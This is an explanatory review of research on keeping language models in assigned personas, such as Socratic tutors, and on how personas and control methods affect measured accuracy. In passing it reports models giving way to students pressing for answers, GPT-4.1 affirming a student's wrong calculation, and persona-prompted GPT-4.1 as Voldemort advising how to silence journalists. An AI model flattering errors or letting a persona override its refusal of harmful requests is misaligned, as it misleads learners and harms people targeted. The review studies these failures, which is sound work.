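# Persona consistency and task performance in controlled language models

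## What does it mean to control a language model's persona?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. The people who deploy one usually want it to write in a particular manner, so they specify a character, a role or a standing rule in the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation. The character or manner that the system prompt asks for is the model's persona. Models often fail to keep to their personas, especially in long conversations. Researchers have built several methods that help a model keep to its persona while it runs, but some of them also make the model worse at its tasks.

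*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Socratic tutor, which asks probing questions and withholds direct answers, and whose value depends on doing so for a whole session. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a similar product, a ChatGPT feature that runs on system instructions the company wrote with teachers and scientists. In the blog post *OpenAI*, Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print what appears to be the prompt. It assigns the role of an "approachable-yet-dynamic teacher" and adds rules such as "Guide users, don't just give answers."

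Withholding the answer seems to matter for learning. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly a thousand secondary-school students. Compared with students who never had a chatbot, those who had an ordinary one did better in practice but worse on a later exam without it. A version with Socratic guardrails kept the practice gain and removed the later loss.

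The tutor can fail by dropping the role. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a Socratic prompt to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had a second model play a student who kept asking for the answer, for up to 16 turns. They counted the tutor as giving way if it handed over the solution, lectured, stopped asking questions or let a misconception pass. It gave way in 68% of the maths dialogues. Students who pretended to have mastered the material, or who pleaded distress, got it to give way about half as often. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2025 is a poor guide to how often a current leading model would give way.

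A model can also keep its role and get the subject wrong. In *Discerning minds or generic tutors?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) record an exchange in which a student calculates a divisor as 30 when the correct value is 36. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 congratulates the student and builds the next step on 30. The tutoring is still warm and step-by-step, so a test of the persona alone would find little wrong. Across the benchmark, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.87 out of 1 for affirming right answers and 0.43 for correcting wrong ones.

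Some evidence suggests that fixing one failure can worsen the other. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a test of tutoring models, found that specializing a model for teaching somewhat reduced its ability to solve problems. In Liu and colleagues' figures, SocraticLM, a model trained for Socratic tutoring, scored 0.14 for correcting errors, while the general model it was built from scored 0.41. Training changed these models, so the results don't establish whether strengthening the persona of an already trained model has the same effect. That depends on how the model gets from a prompt to a word.

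### From the prompt to the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The updated vectors, one for each token at each layer, are called the model's activations.

Inside each layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head compares the current token with every token so far and gives each a weight:

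αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

The head computes the vector q from the current token's activation and the vector kⱼ from that of token j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The formula is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The head then mixes information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the current token's activation.

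Because the weights add up to 1, weight that falls on the student's latest message cannot also fall on the system prompt. The head's attention share is the portion that falls on the system prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this share shrank from one turn of a conversation to the next. In a standard model, the system prompt is a run of tokens at the front of the sequence, and it affects the reply only through attention.

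After its last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities. Suppose a student has written "please just tell me" and the tutor's reply can begin with only two tokens: "What", which would begin a guiding question and has a logit of 1, and "The", which would begin "The answer is" and has a logit of 2. Softmax gives "What" a 27% chance and "The" a 73% chance. Adding 2 to the logit for "What" swaps the percentages. A modest change to the logits can therefore determine whether the tutor keeps its role. But a method that changes the logits at every step also changes them for the tokens that express the mathematics.

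Training explains why "The" might start ahead. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust its weights (the learned numbers that define it, as distinct from the attention weights above) in post-training to make its replies helpful and harmless. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes an articulate, knowledgeable, accommodating assistant the default, and that a prompt often fails to override it. They told Qwen-2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, to act as a student who struggles with maths. It still answered 91% of a set of school word problems correctly, compared with 92.5% when told to act as a strong student. Similarly, *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that standard models acting as tutors tended to solve the problem for the student, even under carefully engineered prompts.

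### Personas, instructions and the default assistant

A persona prompt calls for a whole manner of behaving and leaves most of it unstated, whereas a single instruction such as "reply in French" or "use no commas" sets one requirement that someone can check. Dong and colleagues call a prompt like "act like a child" opaque shorthand, since no user could list every constraint it implies. In practice, prompts mix the two. A template in *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively* (2026), meant for instructors building a tutor, has one block for the persona and another for core rules. The first rule forbids giving solutions right away.

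Research on personas also overlaps with research on lasting instructions. Li and colleagues at Harvard and Northeastern first used the term "persona drift" for the loss of prompted behaviour as a conversation grows, then renamed it "instruction drift". Their 100 test prompts explain the change, because some describe a character but others set the reply's language, its format or a fact for the model to remember. Results on lasting instructions are therefore often relevant to personas, and vice versa.

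Because of this overlap, the same kind of rule can be used to measure either persona control or task performance. Dong and colleagues moved format rules from an established test into the system prompt and counted obedience as a success for their control method. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, attached similar rules to the user's task and counted disobedience as harm caused by the persona. Neither choice is wrong, since the classification depends on whether the rule is part of the standing behaviour being tested or part of the task that the persona should not disrupt.

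The default assistant is also a kind of character, the one that remains when the system prompt is empty. Studies usually use it as the no-persona baseline, running the same model on the same task without a persona. They set up this baseline differently. Luz de Araujo and colleagues leave the persona out altogether, while Dong and colleagues use a default prompt similar to "You are a helpful assistant". Models also tend to revert to the default as a persona fades. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that as their dialogues lengthened, the replies of models with a persona grew more like those of the same models without one.

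### Four families of control

Inference-time control changes a model's behaviour while it runs and leaves its learned weights alone. The methods fall into four families:

- Reminders put the persona back into the conversation at intervals, either as the full prompt or as a sentence or two. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compare both.
- Attention changes raise the share of attention that goes to the system prompt, as in split-softmax, the method Li and colleagues proposed.
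- Contrastive decoding runs the model with the persona prompt and again with a default or opposite prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits.
- Activation steering shifts the activations along a direction that researchers have linked to the wanted behaviour.

Each family of methods has its own measure of control strength: how often the reminder appears, how much the attention share rises, how much the method multiplies the difference in logits, or how far it moves along the direction. The families also differ in the access they require. Reminders require only text input, contrastive decoding requires the logits, and the other two require the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not normally expose.

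Fine-tuning instead trains the persona into the model's weights. Shao and colleagues' training method cut the collapse rate on maths problems from 68% to 32%, and the tutor seldom refused legitimate requests. But each new persona needs its own data and training run, and Dong and colleagues warn that the model may lose other skills in the process. OpenAI started with a prompt for study mode because it could revise one quickly, and accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a result. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

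Pisan instead left enforcement to software around the model. Ordinary code limits how much help each turn may give, and separate checks catch replies that exceed the limit. His success criteria are worth borrowing because they cover both excessive help and unnecessary intervention. At least 95% of replies to students trying to get the answer must stay within the limit, and the checks may send back no more than 5% of replies to students who really need help.

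### The question, and three costs

For inference-time control, the question is whether task performance falls as control strength rises, and if so, by how much and on which tasks. Task performance means how well the model does what the user asks, apart from the persona.

Dong and colleagues increased the strength of contrastive decoding in two steps on Qwen-2.5-14B. With the strong-student persona, accuracy on the word problems fell from 92.5% to 90.0% and then 75.5%. With the struggling-student persona, it fell from 91.0% to 31.5% and then 11.0%. The researchers wanted the struggling student's much larger drop, since a convincing weak student gets sums wrong, so only the strong student's drop counts as damage.

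Even a fall that is plainly damage can have three sources.

First, the persona itself may lower task performance before anyone applies a control method. Researchers can test this by running the same task with and without the persona in a short conversation. Ji and colleagues did this with requests from real users and found that a persona lowered strict obedience to explicit rules by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, though it also added expert depth in most of them. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that an expert persona lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but improved them on some writing and extraction tasks.

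The control method may itself reduce task performance. Holding the persona fixed and changing only the control strength isolates this effect, as in the strong-student figures above. The persona is the same at both strengths, so it cannot explain the drop from 92.5% to 75.5%.

Long conversations also degrade a model's replies, even without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In those built around practical requests, the quality of replies to general instructions eventually declined both for models with a persona and for the no-persona baseline. Without that baseline, researchers could easily have attributed the decline to the persona.

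The performance losses from a persona and from reminders of it do not simply add up, because a persona that has faded presumably no longer lowers performance much. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interview-style dialogues, models with a persona began below the baseline on general instructions and caught up with it as the conversation went on. If the loss does fade with the persona, a reminder that revives the persona at round 80 should bring back the persona's own loss too, and comparing runs with and without the reminder at that point would make the whole loss look like the reminder's effect. Separating the two losses requires a no-persona run of the same length and a measurement from early in the conversation, while the persona is still intact.

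## How is persona consistency measured?

Studies of persona control measure consistency by giving a numerical score to how well a model's replies fit the persona. Researchers choose how to prompt the replies (with a fixed question, a questionnaire or an ordinary conversation) and who or what scores them (a short program, a person or another model). Both choices affect the scores, sometimes enough to change whether a study finds drift.

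### A probe question and a scoring rule

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, the renamed version of their persona drift paper, do without human raters and judge models altogether. Each of their tests needs two system prompts, an opening line, a probe question and a scoring function. It has four steps:

1. Two copies of the same model receive different system prompts. One copy plays the user, and the other is the agent under test.
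2. The user copy opens with a randomly chosen line, such as "What's your take on celebrity culture?" The copies then talk for eight rounds, with one message from each per round.
3. The researchers go back to a given round, replace the user's message with the probe question, and have the agent answer it with the earlier conversation still in its context.
4. A Python function scores the new answer from 0 to 1, where a higher score means closer obedience to the system prompt.

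Repeating the last two steps for every round shows how obedience changes as the conversation grows. The probes never enter the conversation, so an obedient answer at round 3 cannot remind the agent of its instructions at round 4.

In the paper's main example, the agent's system prompt is "Always reply in French" and the probe is "What do you do in London as a tourist?" The function runs langdetect, a language-detection program, on the answer and returns the probability that it is French, or 0 if no French is detected. The user copy is prompted to be constantly joyful. A neutral question would barely test this, so the probe is "Describe the most disappointing experience you had", and a second program scores how positive the answer's wording is.

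The 100 system prompts fall into five categories (character, language, format, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers), and each prompt has its own scoring function. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs of prompts. Obedience fell markedly within eight rounds in LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, and by 10% in GPT-3.5. They also gave the agent the user copy's probe and scored its answer with the user copy's function. By this measure, the agent gradually adopted the user copy's instruction.

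That last result points to a weakness in the set-up. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that when two models talk to each other, the effect of a long conversation can't be separated from the effect of the partner. Li and colleagues repeated the test with an empty system prompt for the user copy and concluded that the partner's persona was not the source of the drift, but the partner was still a model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instead took the user's side of every dialogue from a fixed list of questions and requests.

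A scoring function always gives the same reply the same score and takes very little compute, but it only works for instructions that can be reduced to a rule. A program can check whether a Socratic tutor's reply contains a question mark, but not whether the question would help the student. Even the French score is narrow, since a fluent French reply that ignored London would score very well.

### Judges with a rubric

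For characters, researchers usually give the scoring to a judge model, a language model that grades replies against a written rubric. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used Atla Selene Mini, an open model built for evaluation. Their personas were eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The judge explained its reasoning and then rated each reply from 1 to 5 on three scales:

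- Knowledge is how well the reply agrees with the character's background.
- Style is how well its content and tone reflect the character's personality and values.
- In-character consistency is how well it avoids references to being a language model or to the prompt.

Separate scales are useful because a reply can do well on one and badly on another. If the model playing Lestat gave an accurate life story in the tone of an encyclopedia, it should score well for knowledge and badly for style. The third scale is probably the easiest to do well on, because its rubric is mostly about avoiding out-of-character references. The top score also requires a reply "fully consistent with the role", but a generic answer could still score well.

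Ji and colleagues broke the judgment into smaller pieces. Their judge, the open model Qwen3.5-397B, answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for each task, and had to point to evidence in the reply for each answer. The share of items passed then became a score from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4 × (items passed / items that apply)

A reply that passed three of four items would score 4. Three of the measures concern style: whether the register suits the task and audience, whether the reply reflects the perspective and experience of the assigned role, and whether the voice stays the same from turn to turn. Models scored lower on perspective than on the other two, so it seems easier for them to sound like a cardiologist than to approach a case as one would.

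This is why a judge that rewards surface style is a problem. Luz de Araujo and colleagues evidently foresaw it, because in one rubric they tell the judge not to prefer longer or more emotional replies unless those replies fit the character. That instruction may not be enough to prevent the problem.

The persona can also affect the task score. In the same study, the judge's rubric for general requests puts accuracy first but favours the more in-character reply when two are about equally accurate. A model could therefore score higher on task performance because of its persona, which would make any trade-off between the two look a little smaller than it is.

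### Asking the model about itself

Researchers can also question the model about its persona directly. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked their characters questions from the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire that covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model answered in its own words, and the judge converted the answers into trait scores. They then calculated the average gap between these scores and reference values for the character. Five trait scores leave out much of a persona, though, since a tutor who lectures and a tutor who asks questions could have identical profiles.

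Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between a simulated client and a responder, need neither a rubric nor reference values. They ask the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation begins, and repeat the questions at intervals. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Drift at turn t is then

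drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding model. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so an unchanged answer gives a drift of 0.

This measure works for any persona that can answer questions, but it compares the model only with itself, so a model that never took on the persona would get a perfect score if it gave the same wrong answers throughout. It also counts every change as a fault. Many of the simulated clients are anxious or depressed people seeking advice, and one who felt better after good advice would be counted as having drifted.

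Both methods also rely on the model's self-reports, and there is good evidence that these can stay in character when its behaviour does not.

### In character when asked, out of character in conversation

Clinical psychologists often collect both a person's self-report and a report from somebody who knows them. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models that play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They used the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, which have matching self-report and observer forms. Each form gives a score from 0 to 36, with higher scores for stronger symptoms.

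Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, played students with high, moderate or low levels of symptoms. Each "student" talked to a friend about the school day for nine turns. After every third turn, the model filled in the self-report form, and three judge models that had not seen the persona prompt rated the last three turns on the observer form. The model completed the self-report on a copy of the conversation, so the questions about symptoms could not act as a reminder.

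For the high-symptom students, the self-report score changed by 0.1 points over the conversation, while the observer score fell by 4.0. For the moderate-symptom students, the changes were −0.3 and −2.8. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, found much the same split with seven models and 18 turns. High-symptom self-reports rose by 0.2, while observer scores fell by 3.5. That fall was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

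Self-reports can also hide a persona's effect. In a separate experiment by the school simulation's researchers, models were told only "You are a student", with no mention of ADHD, and described a typical school day. They gave themselves an average of 18.2 on the questionnaire, practically the same as the 18.0 from models playing students with moderate symptoms. But judges who read the descriptions gave 4.4 to the plain students and 16.6 to the moderate ones.

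A falling observer score does not prove that the model has lost the persona. As the conversation moves to other topics, the model may have fewer occasions to mention a missed deadline or a lapse of attention, and judges can rate only what is in the text. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues raise this possibility, and one of their experiments is relevant to it. When they replaced the friend with nine fixed messages about a lecture, group work and homework, the observer score for high-symptom students fell by 0.1 points instead of 4.0.

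The fixed messages may have sustained the persona or only given it regular chances to appear, and the experiment cannot show which. They also make the conversation less natural and may mechanically draw out the traits that the judges are looking for.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents faced a suitable probe question at every round, so they always had an occasion to follow their instructions, but they still followed them less over time. A lack of occasions therefore cannot explain all drift, at least for simple instructions in older models. The cause of drift matters when choosing a control method. If the persona is intact and only the topic has changed, enforcing the persona more strongly may just make the student bring up symptoms uninvited.

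Leins and colleagues used a longer form of the observer scale in their study of reminders, with 18 items and a range of 0 to 54. Four judge models rated each stretch of four messages without seeing the persona prompt. The researchers compared each conversation with its own first rating, so this measures stability rather than fit to the persona. A student whose symptoms began far too mild and stayed that way would count as perfectly stable. For one type of reminder, a monitoring model wrote the text using scores on the same 18 items later used to evaluate it, so some of any improvement could come from tailoring the reminders to those items.

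### Testing how deep a persona goes

Personascope, a test that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, puts the persona under pressure, while all the instruments above leave it mostly undisturbed. It has 30 items, each with a prompt and a rubric. GPT-4.1 sorts the replies into categories, and an item's score is the share of repeated runs that fall in the target category.

The items count toward two totals. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model claims to be the character and keeps claiming this when told to step out of the role. Value drift measures how far the persona changes what the model will do, mostly on harmful or morally loaded requests.

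The researchers turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways: with a system prompt, with example exchanges placed in the conversation, and with two kinds of fine-tuning. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort in similar words. Then they were asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version given example exchanges refused, much as the ordinary assistant would. The other three gave advice, and the system-prompt version did so in a full villain's voice. On a test consisting only of the question "Who are you?", all four would have scored about the same.

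Value drift is less useful for harmless personas. Five of its six components measure refusals and alignment with ordinary values, so a persona based on Marie Curie scored near zero even when the model adopted it deeply. A Socratic tutor would presumably score near zero too, whether it guided its students or gave them the answers.

The results also depend heavily on wording. One item, which tested how a fine-tuned Voldemort described itself when told to step out of character, scored 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. Another fell from 0.94 to 0.55. Berczi and colleagues therefore use the open versions for their main results. Most of their configurations had only eight samples per prompt, and their error estimates do not cover the effect of rewording, so small differences between two personas on this test mean little.

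### How reliable are the judges?

Li and colleagues' functions, Luo and Laban's distances and the ADHD self-reports need no judge model, but the other scores above all depend on one. The usual check is to have people grade some of the same replies and see how often they agree with the judge. Raw agreement can mislead, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

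κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of items. By chance they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so pₑ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 89% of items, kappa is (0.89 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.66.

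Luz de Araujo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 between their judge and one of the paper's authors, who rated 250 responses. They call this substantial agreement. Only 50 of those responses were dialogue replies, the kind graded on the knowledge, style and in-character scales. The rest came from the study's other tests, including one for refusals of harmful requests, so the overall kappa is limited evidence of agreement on the persona scales.

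Ji and colleagues ran a larger check, in which three annotators worked through 2,443 checklist items without knowing which replies came from a model with a persona. Kappa between the judge and each annotator was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70. Between the annotators themselves it was 0.62, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. The overall figures hide large differences among the three style measures:

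| Measure | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective of the assigned role | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Register suited to task and audience | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Same style from turn to turn | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Ji and colleagues suggest that graders can check a role's perspective against a definite persona, whereas suitable register and steady style are matters of taste. The annotators also agreed poorly on register and style, and the researchers draw no quantitative conclusions from those two measures.

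Kappa itself may be part of the problem. Models scored high on both measures, and when nearly every item passes, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. For example, if two graders each pass 95% of items and agree on 94%, kappa is only 0.37.

For the ADHD scales, the researchers instead report the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts rather than disagreement between raters. Leins and colleagues found 0.90 for a single judge and 0.97 for the average of four, but did not compare their judges with people. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that judge models may agree because they share biases. They had five psychologists rate 20 texts, and the psychologists' average had a correlation of 0.95 with the judges' average (95% confidence interval 0.57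 to 0.99).

Those 20 texts were single accounts of a working day, so the check did not cover the later turns of a conversation, where the drift appears. In the 18-turn conversations, agreement among the judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Some of that decline may be an effect of how agreement is calculated, since the texts differ less as personas fade. Either way, the ratings are least certain at the end of a conversation, where they matter most for measuring drift.

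A judge model that agrees well with people may also give different results from another judge. Ji and colleagues had four judge models score the same 200 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair written with a persona and one without. All four rated the replies with a persona as more complete pieces of work. For consistency about the task from turn to turn, the persona raised scores by about 0.1 points on the five-point scale when Qwen or Gemini was the judge, but lowered them by 0.4 or more when GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge.

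## Does a persona prompt lower accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests?

Results conflict on whether a persona lowers accuracy when models answer the same questions with and without one. Expert roles lowered accuracy in some studies, made no difference in others, and raised it by 10 points or more in a few. Accuracy on questions with known answers is easier to measure than persona consistency because a program can mark the answers, but much of the conflict still seems to come from differences in how the tests score replies.

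### Two tests that reward different things

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers use MMLU to test general knowledge and to check how much a control method damages a model as the method's strength increases. In a common version, they put five solved questions before each new one and count the most probable next token among the letters A to D as the answer, without having the model write anything. A persona can then affect the score only by changing which letter is most probable.

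MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, maths, coding, extraction (pulling information out of a text), STEM and humanities. Each question has a follow-up that builds on the first reply. A judge model gives every reply a single rating from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity, so good presentation can make up for a mistake. Each category score is an average of only 20 ratings. Ji and colleagues found that models with a persona also follow explicit format rules less well, but neither test focuses on such rules.

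### A loss on MMLU and a mixed result on MT-Bench

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason ran both tests on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three were ordinary models trained to follow instructions. A fourth, Mixtral, uses only part of its network for each token. The other two were reasoning-distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

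The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 12 personas. Eight were experts, one for each MT-Bench category, and the other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona had three versions, about 150, 75 and 5 tokens long. The shortest version of the maths persona is "You are a mathematician," and the longest describes somebody who double-checks every arithmetic operation.

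MMLU accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. The shortest persona, at five tokens, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the loss seen with the longest. On MT-Bench, the long expert personas raised scores for extraction (by 0.65), STEM (0.60), reasoning (0.40), writing and roleplay. They lowered scores for coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and maths (0.10). On a maths question about the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona and scored 9. With the maths persona, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5.

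The paper does not say which models these summary figures cover, but they cannot be averages over all six. The full results give no-persona MMLU scores for every model except Mixtral, which would have had to score 124% for the six to average 71.6%. The figures almost certainly describe Qwen2.5-7B alone, which scored 71.7% in the full results. Its changes in reasoning, STEM and coding match the summary exactly. However, its extraction score rose by 0.20 in the full results, compared with 0.65 in the summary, and its humanities score fell by 0.85, compared with 0.20.

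The full results compare each model without a persona and with a long persona chosen to suit the subject:

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, persona | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
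| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

All five models lost accuracy on MMLU, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. MT-Bench scores showed no consistent direction of change, and the changes in individual categories were small compared with their margins of error. Qwen's coding score, for example, fell from 7.40 ± 0.58 to 6.75 ± 1.0.

### Do personas interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. Pretraining on text gives a model its facts, while later instruction tuning teaches it tone, format and when to refuse. They suggest that a persona prompt, which is itself an instruction, strengthens what instruction tuning taught and interferes with recall of what the model learned in pretraining. If so, personas should help with writing, extraction and safety, and hurt performance on MMLU, maths and coding.

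The safety results are consistent with this. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers, the long safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. But that persona is close to an instruction to refuse, so this is weak evidence about how personas affect knowledge.

The MT-Bench results fit this explanation less well. Reasoning scores rose while maths scores fell, although both depend on chains of logical steps and Hu and colleagues list reasoning among the abilities that come from pretraining. They attribute the rise to better-structured answers, but better structure should have helped with maths too. STEM questions need recall as much as humanities questions do, yet their scores moved in opposite directions. Mistral's scores fell in all eight categories, including extraction, which should have improved but dropped from 8.98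 to 6.25.

Even the MMLU losses may not be failures of recall. The researchers had no expert persona for two of the test's four subject groups, social sciences and "other", so they used the helpful-assistant persona for both. In the full results, Qwen's whole loss came from those two groups, and its STEM and humanities scores did not change, though the summary figures show losses in all four. With the same persona, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.0% on "other" but only 21.8% on social sciences. A model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing, and it seems unlikely that one prompt would erase knowledge of social science but not of other subjects. Perhaps the prompt made the model favour certain answer letters regardless of the question. Replacing Llama's default system prompt with an empty one also lowered its score by 4.4 points, so some of its loss may have come from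 removing the default.

Every persona improved the two reasoning-distilled models' average scores in reasoning, coding and STEM, whether or not it suited the subject. Hu and colleagues conclude that any long, structured text triggers the reasoning habits these models learned from DeepSeek-R1. This agrees with their view that personas amplify what later training taught, but it also means that the persona's content hardly mattered. A text of the same length without a persona would have tested the idea directly, but the study did not include one. Despite the gains, R1-Qwen's MT-Bench average did not rise, and its MMLU accuracy fell by 18 points.

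### Expert roles in other studies

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions. The current version of the paper covers nine open models. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role, and some lowered it. Accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher with roles from the question's field than with other roles.

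None of the 162 roles significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the nine models. Hu and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points with equally short personas, on questions from the same test. A loss of that size should probably have shown up in a sample of 2,410 questions, so it may depend on something in Hu and colleagues' set-up, such as their exact prompts or scoring method.

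*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on harder questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. On 198 PhD-level science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model. On 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, gaining 8.9 points from an engineering persona. All six models are much weaker than today's leading ones, and most of the open models in the other studies are even weaker.

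Some of the losses in that study were signs of persona consistency rather than damage, like the wrong answers of Dong and colleagues' struggling student. When told to be a layperson, a young child or a toddler, o4-mini got fewer answers right. When told to be an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in about 42% of trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

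*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat better results for expert personas across nine open models and 27 tasks. Expert personas either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with a fairly specialized expert persona chosen for each question, such as an expert in ancient history. Gemma-2-27B lost accuracy on 22% of tasks with very narrow expert personas and gained accuracy on half as many.

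The largest gains come from medicine, where a role can bias the model's answers. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked medical models whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 points in emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 in routine ones. The same pattern would appear if the roles only made the models more likely to recommend emergency care, without improving their medical knowledge.

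Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, report gains of 2.9 to 11.2 points from roles that matched the medical specialty. But choosing a matching role requires knowing the specialty beforehand, and the role can then serve as a hint. One of their tasks was to sort hospital notes into 17 disease groups, where the role of cardiologist is a strong hint that the note concerns the heart. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which used a more general role ("You are a senior physician taking a licensing examination"), role-play prompts lowered accuracy in all five models on all three sets of clinical questions.

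A single rating of open-ended answers can hide what a role does. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and a judge model rated six qualities of the answers on a five-point scale. With their best method of choosing a role, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, while accuracy barely changed (4.05 to 4.01). The average of all six qualities was 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with one. MT-Bench combines depth, clarity and accuracy into one number, so the gains and losses Hu and colleagues found there do not necessarily reflect changes in accuracy.

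### Details that should not matter

A persona can lower accuracy even when it has nothing to do with the subject. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave their models one of 12 names, or a line such as "Your favorite color is green." For each task they then calculated

robustness = minₚ [accuracy(p) − accuracy(no persona)]

where p runs over the names or the colours. A score of 0 means that even the worst of them did no harm. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points.

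Taking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the usual effect, because some names would fall below the baseline by chance. But names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly in a separate analysis of average effects, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. This makes losses from expert personas harder to interpret, because if a favourite colour can lower accuracy, a drop after "You are a mathematician" may have little to do with the expertise it names.

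The rest of the prompt also affects results. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave 41 personas to small Llama and Qwen models in 48 settings, which combined four wordings of the persona, four of the question and three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token). The best and worst personas differed between a stable setting and an unstable one. Overall, the wording of the question affected results more than the temperature or the wording of the persona.

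They also checked whether a model with a given persona got the same questions right each time:

instability = 1 − (questions right in every setting / questions right in at least one)

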